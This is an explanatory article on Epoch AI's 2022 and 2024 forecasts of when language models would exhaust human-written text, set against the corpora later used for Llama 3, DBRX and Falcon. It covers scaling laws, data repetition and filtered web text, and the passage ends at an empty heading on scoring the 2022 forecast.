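# Forecasts of when AI would run out of human text, compared with the training data actually used

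## What the forecasts predict and how they can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text written by people. The supply of that text is finite and grows slowly, while the amount developers use for training grew quickly for more than a decade. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI trends, have twice forecast when the amount used would equal the supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In a revision with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

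### How a model uses text

A language model's training starts with pretraining. A program feeds the model passages of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the piece that actually followed more likely. Because the correct next piece is already in the passage, nobody has to label the data, and almost any readable text can be used. Researchers track progress with the loss, a measure of prediction error on text kept out of training.

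Tokens are pieces of text, such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Villalobos and colleagues use the rule of thumb that one token averages about 0.8 English words, so a book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is about eight million such books. The 2022 forecast is in words and the 2024 forecast is in tokens, so their figures need to be converted to the same unit before they can be compared.

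"Training data" can refer to two different quantities. Corpus size, or dataset size, is the number of distinct tokens that a developer has collected. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* illustrates this with bird photographs. A learner who studies 100 pictures has a training set of 100, however many times they see each one. Tokens processed is the total that the model reads, including repeats. One reading of the whole corpus is a pass, or "epoch" in research papers. In the simplest case, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calculates tokens processed as distinct tokens multiplied by passes, so a corpus of 2 trillion tokens read twice makes 4 trillion tokens processed. The calculation is less simple when developers repeat only the parts they value most, as they often do. According to Epoch AI's table of models, Meta's LLaMA-65B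 processed 1.4 trillion tokens from a corpus slightly smaller than that.

### Why larger models were expected to need larger corpora

The expectation came from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs and then use to predict the loss of a large one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the loss L of a model with N parameters that has processed D tokens as a sum of three terms:

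L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, since no model can fully predict the next word of a human sentence. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe the term with N as the loss added by having too small a model and the term with D as the loss added by having too little text. If the model grows while the amount of text stays fixed, only the N term shrinks, so B/D^β eventually accounts for most of the loss above E.

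Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can therefore increase parameters or tokens, but not both. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Analysis by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each (the square root of ten). They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's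 60.0%.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the working rule. Under this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion tokens, and training it takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. With a hundred times more compute, the best model for that budget has a trillion parameters and needs about 20 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections went up to a model with 10 trillion parameters, which they estimated would need 216 trillion tokens.

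The rule is only approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an empirical calibration rather than a direct result of the fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups had confirmed the roughly equal growth of model size and text. It adds that the best ratio of text to model size is lower when the text is of higher quality. Better filtering therefore reduces both the supply of text and the amount needed.

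Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. Each of the models below would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train:

| Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1.25 | Undertraining |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | Compute-optimal |
| 25 billion | 8 trillion | 320 | Overtraining |

For a given training budget, overtraining produces a somewhat worse but smaller model, which costs less each time someone uses it. For a company with many users, the saving can outweigh the loss in quality. Meta's Llama 3-70B processed 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter in Epoch AI's table, about ten times the rule. The ratio is harder to interpret for models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, has a ratio of 15.5 tokens per parameter counting all parameters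 and 484 counting only the active ones. Overtraining matters for the forecasts because it raises the demand for text without any increase in compute. In the table, the overtrained model needs four times as much text as the compute-optimal one.

### Stock, effective stock and full use

The stock is the estimated amount of public human-written text at a given time. It excludes private messages and other text that developers cannot lawfully or practically collect. Much of the stock is spam, boilerplate or other poor material, so in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated an effective stock by removing low-quality text and then adding an allowance for useful repetition. For example, if 100 trillion tokens remain after filtering and repetition triples their value, the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, which is also the paper's central estimate.

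The allowance for repetition rests on experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion distinct tokens and another of the same size on 44 billion distinct tokens read four times. The repeated text led to a loss only 0.5% higher. From about 400 runs they fitted a formula for what repetition is worth. With U distinct tokens and R passes after the first, the repeated corpus has the value of

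U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are thus worth about 3.7 times the corpus, and 16 passes about 10.5 times. However many passes follow, the total never exceeds 16 times.

Later work has moved that ceiling in both directions. Lovelace and colleagues found that the formula does not account for overfitting, in which a model starts to memorize its corpus and gets worse on new text. In their runs, each additional pass did more harm than the one before, and the harm began sooner in large models. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model of 2.2 billion parameters did better after three passes than one of 700 million parameters after ten. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited overfitting with much stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps parameters small)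 and averaged the outputs of several models. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, this method needs about a fifth as much text as standard training to reach the same loss. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the saving may not hold for commercial corpora, which are far larger. Even so, the effective stock of text depends on how developers train as well as on how much people have written.

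Full use, or exhaustion, is the point at which one training run uses a dataset as large as the stock. Only the sizes are compared, so a test doesn't need to show that the run included every available page. For an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter puts full use at a model of 15 trillion parameters. The effective stock already allows for repetition, so it should be compared with the number of tokens processed, including repeats. A stock without that allowance should be compared with the size of the corpus.

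### Three parts that can fail separately

These forecasts combine an estimate of the stock, a growth rate for corpora and an assumption that present trends continue. The predicted date is when the largest corpus would match the stock in size. If the largest corpus is 15 trillion tokens and the stock is 300 trillion, the corpus must grow 20-fold. That takes under three years if corpora triple every year, as those for language models did on average after 2010 according to Our World in Data. It takes a little over four years if they double annually, and more than seven if they grow by 50% a year. The stock's own growth has little effect on the date. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, which would double the demand for tokens each year under the compute-optimal rule.

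Because corpora grow exponentially, an error in the estimated stock of text shifts the predicted date relatively little. If corpora triple every year, a stock ten times larger than expected delays the date by about two years. In their 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues made a similar calculation for text on closed social media platforms and messaging apps. Adding it could raise the total before quality filtering to 3 quadrillion tokens, but would delay the bottleneck by only a year and a half. The date is more sensitive to growth rates. These also depend on business decisions, such as how far to overtrain models, which can't be estimated by counting web pages.

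The third part, that trends continue, is the easiest to overlook because it is stated as a phrase ("if trends continue") and not as a number. It assumes that companies keep buying more compute and using it for pretraining, and that no other material replaces human text. Villalobos and colleagues listed most of these weak points themselves in 2022. They warned that compute might grow more slowly than expected, that scaling laws had been wrong before, and that synthetic data, meaning training text written or rewritten by a model, could make the stock practically infinite. If this assumption fails, corpora can stop growing well before they reach the size of the stock, for reasons unrelated to scarcity.

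Errors in a forecast can also offset each other. A forecaster who underestimates both the stock of text and the growth of training datasets may still predict the right year, so a correct date alone is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it.

### Borne out, refuted or moot

A forecast is correct if training corpora reach the stated stock of text in the stated years. It is wrong if corpora exceed that stock and keep growing, which would show that the stock estimate was too low or excluded text that turned out to be useful. It is also wrong if the stated years pass and corpora are still smaller than the stock. In that case, the growth rate or the assumed trends were wrong, and the stock estimate remains untested.

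A forecast is moot if its date no longer affects progress, for instance because models keep improving after their corpora have stopped growing. This is separate from whether the forecast is correct. A correct forecast can be moot if developers use all the text and find that running out has little effect on progress. A forecast can also be wrong about the date and still matter, if the shortage arrives later than predicted.

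Many developers do not disclose their training corpora, so the largest corpus in existence may be larger than any published figure. A disclosed corpus above the limit would show that a developer had passed it, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that none has. Published totals may also include computer code or synthetic text, and a corpus that exceeds the stock of human text only because it includes synthetic text should not count as passing the limit. The 2024 window is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance of a date outside it. The window stays open until 2032, and before then only corpora that pass the limit and keep growing could refute the forecast.

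### Using all the text and running out of progress

"All the text has been used" and "progress has stalled for lack of text" are different claims, though public discussion often treats them as the same. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of both forecasts, linked them in comments to Fortune (2024), arguing that a developer who hits the limit on data can no longer scale up models efficiently, and that scaling has probably been the most important source of better models. Both points can be partly true, since scaling may become less efficient without stopping, and other sources of improvement may partly replace it.

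According to the loss formula, a developer with D fixed at the size of the stock can still reduce the loss by enlarging the model, but never below E + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this approach, called undertraining, could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. After that, they expected progress to depend on synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images and video, or methods that learn more from each token, and they thought these efforts would probably succeed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, similarly concludes that finding data for training runs with a thousand times the compute of the largest models of the day may be hard, but that synthetic and multimodal data should make the problem surmountable. Knowing when the stock was fully used would not confirm or refute these forecasts.

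A shortage can also slow progress long before anyone has used all the text. Lovelace and colleagues point to mathematics, code and less widely written languages, where the available corpora are often far smaller than developers have the compute to train on. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly observed in 2023 that a compute-optimal model of 530 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens. They noted that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text, so models in those languages were already short of data.

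## 2022: high-quality text expected to run out before 2026

In July 2022, a few months after Hoffmann and colleagues found that training text should grow in step with model size, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would soon limit large language models. Villalobos and colleagues reported the post's main estimate in Epoch's first forecast, an October 2022 paper. The post estimated that there was too little high-quality text for a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, or about 112 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size needs about 2.2 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion words.

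Villalobos and colleagues estimated when text would run out from how much existed, how fast it was growing and how fast developers' datasets were growing. They measured datasets in words of distinct text and made no allowance for repeating it, so their estimates of available text should be compared with corpus size. They separated high-quality text, which developers preferred, from other text on the internet. Their central estimate for high-quality text was 9 trillion words, five times the amount implied by nostalgebraist's limit.

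### Counting high-quality text

Villalobos and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they relied on the judgment of people who build language models. They examined three datasets: the Pile, an open collection; MassiveText, which DeepMind used for Chinchilla; and the dataset behind Google's PaLM model. Typically, about half of the text came from web pages and social media. Books made up 15–20%, scientific papers 10–20%, and code and news less than 10% each. They thought all these sources had one thing in common, which is that someone had already selected the useful material. Reviewers screen scientific papers, volunteer editors revise Wikipedia articles for years, and some datasets include only web pages that readers have upvoted.

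The authors then estimated the total amount of text in three of these categories:

| Source | Main inputs | Estimated words |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words | 0.6 to 1 trillion |
| Digitized books | Two estimates of the number of e-books, averaged, at 100,000 words each | 0.62 to 1.8 trillion |
| Public code | 21 to 65 terabytes of stored code, about a quarter of it current source code | 0.32 to 4.2 trillion |

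The figure for papers is based on an estimate that the web held 114 million scientific articles in English in 2014. The authors raised that number by about 50% because the Web of Science, an index of research papers, had grown by that much since then.

The number of books was harder to estimate. One method started with the million books published in 1996 and assumed growth of 4% a year, which gave 2.6 million new books a year. "But I don't trust this estimate", one of the authors writes in the appendix, noting that other sources ranged from 500,000 to 4 million. Only a fraction of these books, probably 2% to 20%, existed in digital form. The second method was based more directly on digital collections. Amazon's Kindle store had 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive's digital library had 20 million, which suggested a total of 10 to 30 million.

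The authors estimated the amount of code from two large archives of public software. They counted only about a quarter of the stored data, because much of what a software repository holds is a record of past changes. They treated a terabyte of code as 200 billion words. These inputs give about 1.1 to 3.3 trillion words, a narrower range than the paper's, and the authors do not explain the difference.

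Finally, Villalobos and colleagues scaled up from these three categories to a complete dataset. They assumed that books, papers and code would together make up 30–50% of it, as in existing datasets. For example, if the three categories contain 3.6 trillion words and make up 40% of the total, the total is 9 trillion words. This was their central estimate, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. That is about 11 trillion tokens, with an interval of roughly 6 to 21 trillion. They expected this stock to grow by 4–5% a year, in line with the world economy, because researchers, authors and programmers write much of it as part of their work.

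This method does not measure how much good text the web contains. In the example above, the remaining 5.4 trillion words come mostly from web pages, but that number follows entirely from the assumed 40% share. It is less than 6% of the 96 trillion words that the authors estimated for Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. A developer who could extract 20 trillion good words from that archive would have more than twice the estimated limit, without counting any books. The estimate therefore depended on developers continuing to mix their sources in the same proportions as in 2022. Epoch revised this part of the method in 2024.

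The mix also doesn't match the amount of code counted. At the midpoints of the table's ranges, code makes up about half of the words counted, but it made up less than a tenth of the datasets used as templates. Developers who kept to the old proportions could not have used all that code.

### Text of any quality

The paper gave five estimates for the much larger stock of text that it called low-quality. Common Crawl gave the lowest, 96 trillion words. The number of indexed websites suggested 221 trillion, and platforms such as YouTube, Twitter and blogs suggested 441 trillion. A calculation based on internet users each writing 10,000 to 100,000 words a year gave 2 quadrillion. The highest estimate, 146 quadrillion, was for all human speech and writing that any digital device processes, including phone calls.

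Combining the five gave 741 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion. A thousandfold range is of little help in judging how much text a company could actually use, so Villalobos and colleagues added their own interpretation. They thought that a single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion words, and all technology companies together about a quadrillion. Reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort lasting several years, with practices such as recording every text message, phone call and video meeting.

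To project the growth of this stock, they multiplied the number of people by the share who use the internet and assumed that each user writes a constant amount. This model fitted the number of monthly Reddit posts better than simple exponential growth did. In its projection, the stock's growth is about 7% a year in 2022 and falls to about 1% by 2100.

### Projecting demand

In October 2022 the largest language dataset contained about 2 trillion words. The paper's first projection continued the historical trend in dataset size, based on language models going back to 1990. Datasets had doubled every 15.8 months (interval 11.2 to 20.9 months), which is growth of about 69% a year.

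The second projection started from compute. Earlier in 2022, Epoch AI had simulated how much compute the largest training runs would use. This compute was doubling every six months, much faster than hardware was improving, because companies were also spending more. Since spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, the simulations assumed that growth would eventually return to the older pace of doubling about every 20 months. The most heavily weighted scenario had the fast trend lasting about eight more years. The median projection for 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI described these results as "projections, not predictions", meaning that they extended past trends and were not its best guess.

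Villalobos and colleagues converted compute into text with the compute-optimal rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes a compute C of about 0.3 × D² FLOP, so

D = √(C / 0.3)

The median for 2025 corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens, or 13 trillion words, which is more than the estimated stock of high-quality text.

In both projections, datasets could not exceed the stock of text. Once they reached it, they could grow only as fast as people wrote new text. The paper warns that dataset growth would then slow from more than 50% a year to a few percent.

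### The predicted dates

The paper gives a median year and a 90% interval for each combination of stock and projection. The years are decimals, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

| Stock | Past trend | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The compute projection gives the earlier date for high-quality text but the later one for low-quality text because its growth slows over time. While compute doubles every six months, the compute-optimal dataset doubles every 12 months, which is faster than the historical trend. Once compute takes 20 months to double, the dataset takes 40.

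The dates for high-quality text were also much more precise. The stock was less than ten times the size of the largest dataset, so even large errors could move the date by only a few years. The forecast for low-quality text required extending both trends for a decade or more, and it relied on a much less certain estimate of the stock.

### A gap between the inputs and the date

The paper's published median date for running out of high-quality text, based on the past trend in dataset growth, is more than a year earlier than its central figures imply. Growth from 2 to 9 trillion words takes log₂(9/2), or 2.17, doublings. At 15.8 months each, that is about 34 months, from October 2022 to August 2025. The stock also grows by 4–5% a year, so datasets would catch up with it around November 2025, just outside the published 90% interval.

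The paper does not explain why its median date is earlier than its central inputs imply. Even if datasets double every 11.2 months, the fastest rate in the paper's interval, they reach 9 trillion words in October 2024, which is later than the published median. With the central doubling time and a stock of only 4.6 trillion words, the bottom of its interval, datasets reach the limit in May 2024. With the slowest growth and the largest stock, they would not reach it until 2028.

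The compute projection is easier to reproduce. A dataset of 9 trillion words corresponds to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If Epoch AI's 2025 figure refers to the start of the year, the median path reaches that level in mid-2024, a few months after the published date of 2024.1. A simple calculation therefore reproduces only one of the paper's two projections, so the close agreement between them is weaker support than it appears.

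The 2022 paper's historical growth rate, about 1.7-fold a year, also turned out to be low. Epoch AI later estimated that language datasets were growing 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would have gone from 2 to 9 trillion words in about 14 months, by December 2023. Datasets passed 9 trillion words by the spring of 2024, so the published date was closer to what happened than the date implied by the paper's stated inputs.

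### Which wording to score

The paper's forecast for high-quality text varies between sections. In the abstract, the stock runs out "likely before 2026", while the list of key findings gives a likely range of 2023 to 2027. According to the analysis, the stock "will almost surely be exhausted before 2027 if current trends continue". The conclusion predicts exhaustion by 2026 without qualification. When Epoch AI revisited the forecast in 2024, it described the earlier prediction as full use of a stock of about 10 trillion tokens by 2024.

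Whether the forecast was right could depend on which of these versions is used. If a developer first reached the limit in the autumn of 2026, the "before 2027" version would be right but the abstract would be wrong. If that happened in the summer of 2025, the abstract would be right but the 2024 restatement would be wrong.

The fairest wording to score is "before 2026", because it appears in the abstract and Epoch used it when presenting the work to the public. The prediction is stronger than the word "likely" suggests, since both 90% intervals end in 2025, leaving less than a 5% chance of 2026 or later under either projection. The medians, which fall in 2024, are a stricter test of timing. Both tests also need an amount of text, which for these dates is 9 trillion distinct words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

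### The authors' doubts

Villalobos and colleagues attributed about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years to training on more data, and warned that progress could slow without it. But they also gave reasons why running out of high-quality text might not hold AI back. One was that models might become more data-efficient, learning more from each word. Researchers had already made large gains in data efficiency elsewhere, for example in systems that learn to play Atari games from limited experience. Models that combine text with images or other data might also learn things from one kind of data that help with another.

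The paper pointed out that scaling laws had been wrong before, but it misdescribed its example. In a footnote, it described Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis as reducing the extra data needed for ten times as much compute from Kaplan and colleagues' fivefold to threefold. The fivefold figure was for model size, so the change had raised the demand for text, though a future correction could still lower it.

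The supply of text was also uncertain. Synthetic data might extend it, although the authors were unsure how useful synthetic text would be or what it would cost. Governments and large companies could pay people to write more text in specialized fields. Developers might find better ways to extract good text from poor sources, for instance with reliable automatic measures of quality. Better filters could enlarge the high-quality stock without any new writing, and so could affect the weakest part of the 9-trillion estimate, the assumed share of web text.

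In their summary for Epoch's website, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) were more openly skeptical of their conclusions. They wrote that all of them relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that no major innovation in data efficiency would occur. They expected innovation to follow if data became scarce. Unlabeled data had never been a constraint before, so researchers had little reason to economize on it, and many easy improvements probably remained.

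The same summary puts the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. This figure is the geometric mean of estimates from some of Epoch's staff, not a result of the model. In the model, high-quality text had a better than 95% chance of running out before 2026 if trends continued, but the people who built it and their colleagues thought a significant slowdown was unlikely even by 2040.

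Jaime Sevilla, a co-author and Epoch's director, said in early 2023 that developers would probably reach the limits of high-quality text at some point in the decade, a looser claim than the paper's. In the interview, *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning* on the podcast Hear This Idea, he said they could then turn to social media posts and transcribed videos, which might last into the 2030s, or to model-generated text. Researchers were also learning to discard the less useful parts of a dataset with little loss in performance.

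Sevilla thought models could learn from less text mainly because people do. Epoch estimated that a child hears about 140 million words before adulthood, while the largest models of the time used about a trillion, some 7,000 times as many. Sevilla and the interviewer both acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because people also learn from sight and other experience.

A few months later, Epoch came closer to an institutional position in an online comment. Sevilla had announced a dashboard of AI trends on 13 April 2023, according to *Epoch AI*, an index page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One reader asked whether the dashboard's prediction that text would run out by 2040 covered text generated by models. Someone replying on behalf of Epoch, whose name is missing from the surviving copy of the thread, said that it covered only human text. The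 writer said the "current soft consensus" among the staff was that data would probably not be a big obstacle to scaling compared with compute, because generated text and better data efficiency would make up for the shortage, but added that this view came more from intuition than from rigorous research.

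## 2023 to spring 2024: training corpora pass the 2022 limit

In March 2024, 17 months after the first forecast, the data company Databricks released a model trained on about as many words as Villalobos and colleagues had estimated for the entire stock of high-quality text. Three weeks later, Meta announced a corpus a quarter larger. The forecast date was about right, but datasets kept growing because developers had found that carefully filtered web pages could replace much of the curated text that the 2022 estimate treated as scarce.

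### From 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens

| Model | Developer | Release | Tokens | Words, at 0.8 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| DBRX | Databricks | March 2024 | 12 trillion | 9.6 trillion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 12 trillion |

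*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described a training corpus of 2 trillion tokens, a new mix of publicly available text that excluded data from Meta's own products. The size was a compromise between performance and cost, and the models were still improving when training ended. Databricks, in *Introducing DBRX*, reported using 12 trillion tokens of text and code. Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on 18 April and reported a corpus of over 15 trillion tokens, all from publicly available sources, with just over 5% in languages other than English.

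Whether DBRX reached the limit depends on the conversion from tokens to words. At 0.8 words per token, its corpus comes to 9.6 trillion words. Epoch AI's table of models lists 9.0 trillion, apparently because it uses 0.75 words per token. (The table's figure of 15 trillion for Llama 3 counts tokens, so the two entries are not comparable.) The forecast also had the stock growing by 4–5% a year, from 9 trillion words in October 2022 to about 9.6 trillion in March 2024, so DBRX only just reached the limit, if at all. Llama 3 passed it by about 25%, perhaps more, since Meta's new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) produces up to 15% fewer tokens for the same text.

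The 2022 limit counts distinct words, but neither company's announcement gives the amount of training text that was repeated. Repetition may explain why *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's later paper on Llama 3, gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 instead of 2 trillion. Touvron and colleagues up-sampled the most factual sources, so Llama 2 was trained on them more often than on the rest. For Llama 3 to stay below 9 trillion distinct words, though, a quarter of its 15 trillion tokens would have to be repeats.

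Other developers may have passed the limit earlier without disclosing it. Epoch AI's table lists 4.9 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, but OpenAI never published a figure.

### Filtered web pages against curated text

Until 2023, most developers believed they had to add books, papers and other curated sources to web text to train a strong model. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues tested this belief in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), citing Epoch's 2022 forecast as one reason. A compute-optimal model the size of GPT-3 would need at least 3.5 trillion tokens, more than curated sources could supply. Each curated source also needed its own preparation, and some required a license.

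The filtering started with the raw pages in Common Crawl. Software first dropped pages from 4.6 million blocked domains, mostly adult or fraudulent sites, then extracted the main text of each remaining page and discarded anything that wasn't in English. This left 48% of the documents. A second set of rules removed spam, documents full of repeated lines, and stray text such as navigation buttons, which brought the share down to 23%. The last step, deduplication, removed documents nearly identical to others, along with any passage of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. A little over a tenth of the original material remained, totaling 5 trillion tokens.

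Penedo and colleagues then trained small models on this dataset, RefinedWeb, and on several alternatives. The models had the same design and read the same number of tokens: 27 billion for those with 1 billion parameters and 60 billion for those with 3 billion. The scores are average accuracy on six language tasks:

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Web text before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
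| Web text after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered and deduplicated) | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4, an older web dataset | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| The Pile, a curated collection | 53.4% | 57.9% |

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which covers the same experiment, reports a standard deviation of 0.69 points for these scores. RefinedWeb's lead over the Pile is therefore probably real, but its lead over C4 could be chance. In a larger test, models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series. They did so without Wikipedia or the research archive arXiv, which Penedo and colleagues had left out so that other developers could add them separately.

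The Falcon team also checked whether curated text would improve a good web dataset. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and replaced between 1% and 100% of the web text with books, technical writing or conversations. None of the three produced a significant improvement at any proportion. Once books or technical writing made up more than half of the data, accuracy fell, which the team attributed to a loss of variety.

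All these tests used natural-language tasks and fairly small models. Penedo and colleagues concede in a follow-up paper that a model trained only on web pages would probably do badly at programming, and that books might help with long documents, which the tests did not include.

RefinedWeb undermined the 2022 estimate's assumption that books, papers and code must make up 30–50% of a good dataset. Its size was consistent with the estimate, since its 5 trillion tokens are about 4 trillion words, less than the 5.4 trillion words of web text and other material that the central estimate allowed for. *The Falcon Series* reports that books, technical text and code made up 35% of Chinchilla's training data, 16% of LLaMA's and 11% of Falcon's. Applying the 2022 method to these shares, with about 3.6 trillion words of books, papers and code in total, gives a stock of 10 trillion words with Chinchilla's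 mix, 22 trillion with LLaMA's and 33 trillion with Falcon's. Within 18 months of Chinchilla, changes in developers' data mixes had more than tripled the estimated stock without any increase in the amount of text written.

### How quickly repeated text loses value

The 2022 forecast did not account for training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues studied such repetition in experiments published in May 2023. Their models ranged from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and some were trained for as many as 1,500 passes over their data. In one set of runs, the researchers held compute and model size constant and varied only how much of the text was new. In another, they held the amount of distinct text constant, at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens, and varied the number of passes and the model size.

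Their fitted formula gives the value of each further pass as a share of what the same number of fresh tokens would be worth:

| Pass | Value compared with fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 97% |
| 4th | 85% |
| 16th | 38% |
| 40th | 8% |

The formula is too optimistic about data that is repeated many times. In runs with 44 passes over the data, the loss began to rise partway through training, which the formula does not account for.

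Lower loss doesn't always mean better answers, so Muennighoff and colleagues also scored models of 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks. Scores held steady up to about four passes over the data and then declined. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower the language scores. They concluded that a developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it four times, which would give eight times as many useful tokens as the original text.

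The result depends on which data a developer repeats. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole corpus, and contrasted this with earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who found that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Lovelace and colleagues later found that model size also matters, and the largest commercial models are many times bigger than any in these experiments.

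Because text can be repeated in training, reaching a limit like the 2022 one would have mattered less than the forecast implied. A developer who had used all 9 trillion words could have trained a model on them four times and gained about as much as from 33 trillion new words. Repetition does not explain how corpora passed the 2022 limit, however, because that limit was an amount of distinct text.

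### Epoch's explanation of its revision

When Villalobos and colleagues published their second forecast in June 2024, they attributed the change to these two findings. Penedo and colleagues' result let them count far more web text, which raised the earlier estimate of about 10 trillion tokens roughly fivefold. The evidence on repetition raised it by a further factor of two to five.

Multiplying these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens, a little below the new central estimate of 300 trillion, so the factors are best treated as approximate. By these figures, filtered web text raised the estimate at least as much as repetition did.

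This explanation covers only the supply of text and leaves out that datasets had grown much faster than the 15.8-month doubling time in the first paper. Without the upward revision of the stock, a corrected growth rate would have moved the predicted date earlier.

### Whether filtered web text counts as high-quality

A defender of the 2022 estimate could reply that Llama 3 passed a different limit from the paper's. Villalobos and colleagues counted text as high-quality if people had selected it as useful, whereas only software had screened most of the web pages in newer corpora. On this view, developers did run short of high-quality text and made up the difference from the much larger stock of low-quality text, which Villalobos and colleagues expected to last until at least the 2030s.

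Developers could not have kept scaling the old mix of training data for long. To build a corpus of 12 trillion words with even 30% books, papers and code, the lowest share considered in the paper, Meta would have needed 3.6 trillion words of them, which is roughly the paper's estimate of all that existed.

But the old mix was about half web pages and social media, and the paper named filtered web content as one of its high-quality sources. The collections it counted included MassiveWeb, the web portion of DeepMind's MassiveText. Penedo and colleagues took their rules for judging documents from MassiveWeb and added stricter deduplication. It is hard to see why text that passes those rules should count as high-quality in DeepMind's dataset but low-quality in theirs.

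The paper also separated the two kinds of text because models trained on the better kind performed better. Databricks found that its newer training data was better per token than its older data. It trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of DBRX's data and compared it with MPT-7B, an earlier model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The new model scored 39.0% on the company's set of tests, against 30.9% for the old one. With half as many tokens, it still scored 32.1%. Some of the gain may come from a more efficient tokenizer, and Databricks was describing its own product, but a corpus padded with poor text would be unlikely to produce this result.

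Meta's evidence is less direct. It used Llama 2 to label examples of good and bad text, then trained classifiers on those labels to filter the corpus for Llama 3. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues had noted that this kind of filter might invalidate their estimate. Meta estimated that the compute-optimal amount of text for its 8-billion-parameter model was about 200 billion tokens, yet the model was still improving at 15 trillion. However, Meta did not publish a comparison with an equally large corpus of the older kind.

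The reply is stronger for specialized material. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's final mix is about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The share of code is more than twice that of any earlier mix in the Falcon team's comparison. At the usual conversion, the code comes to about 2 trillion words, close to the middle of the 2022 estimate for all public code. A developer who wanted much more code might have run short while web text was still plentiful.

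Given this objection, a narrow claim about curated sources still holds, but the forecast does not, because it was about how large a dataset developers could usefully build.

### Scoring the 2022 forecast

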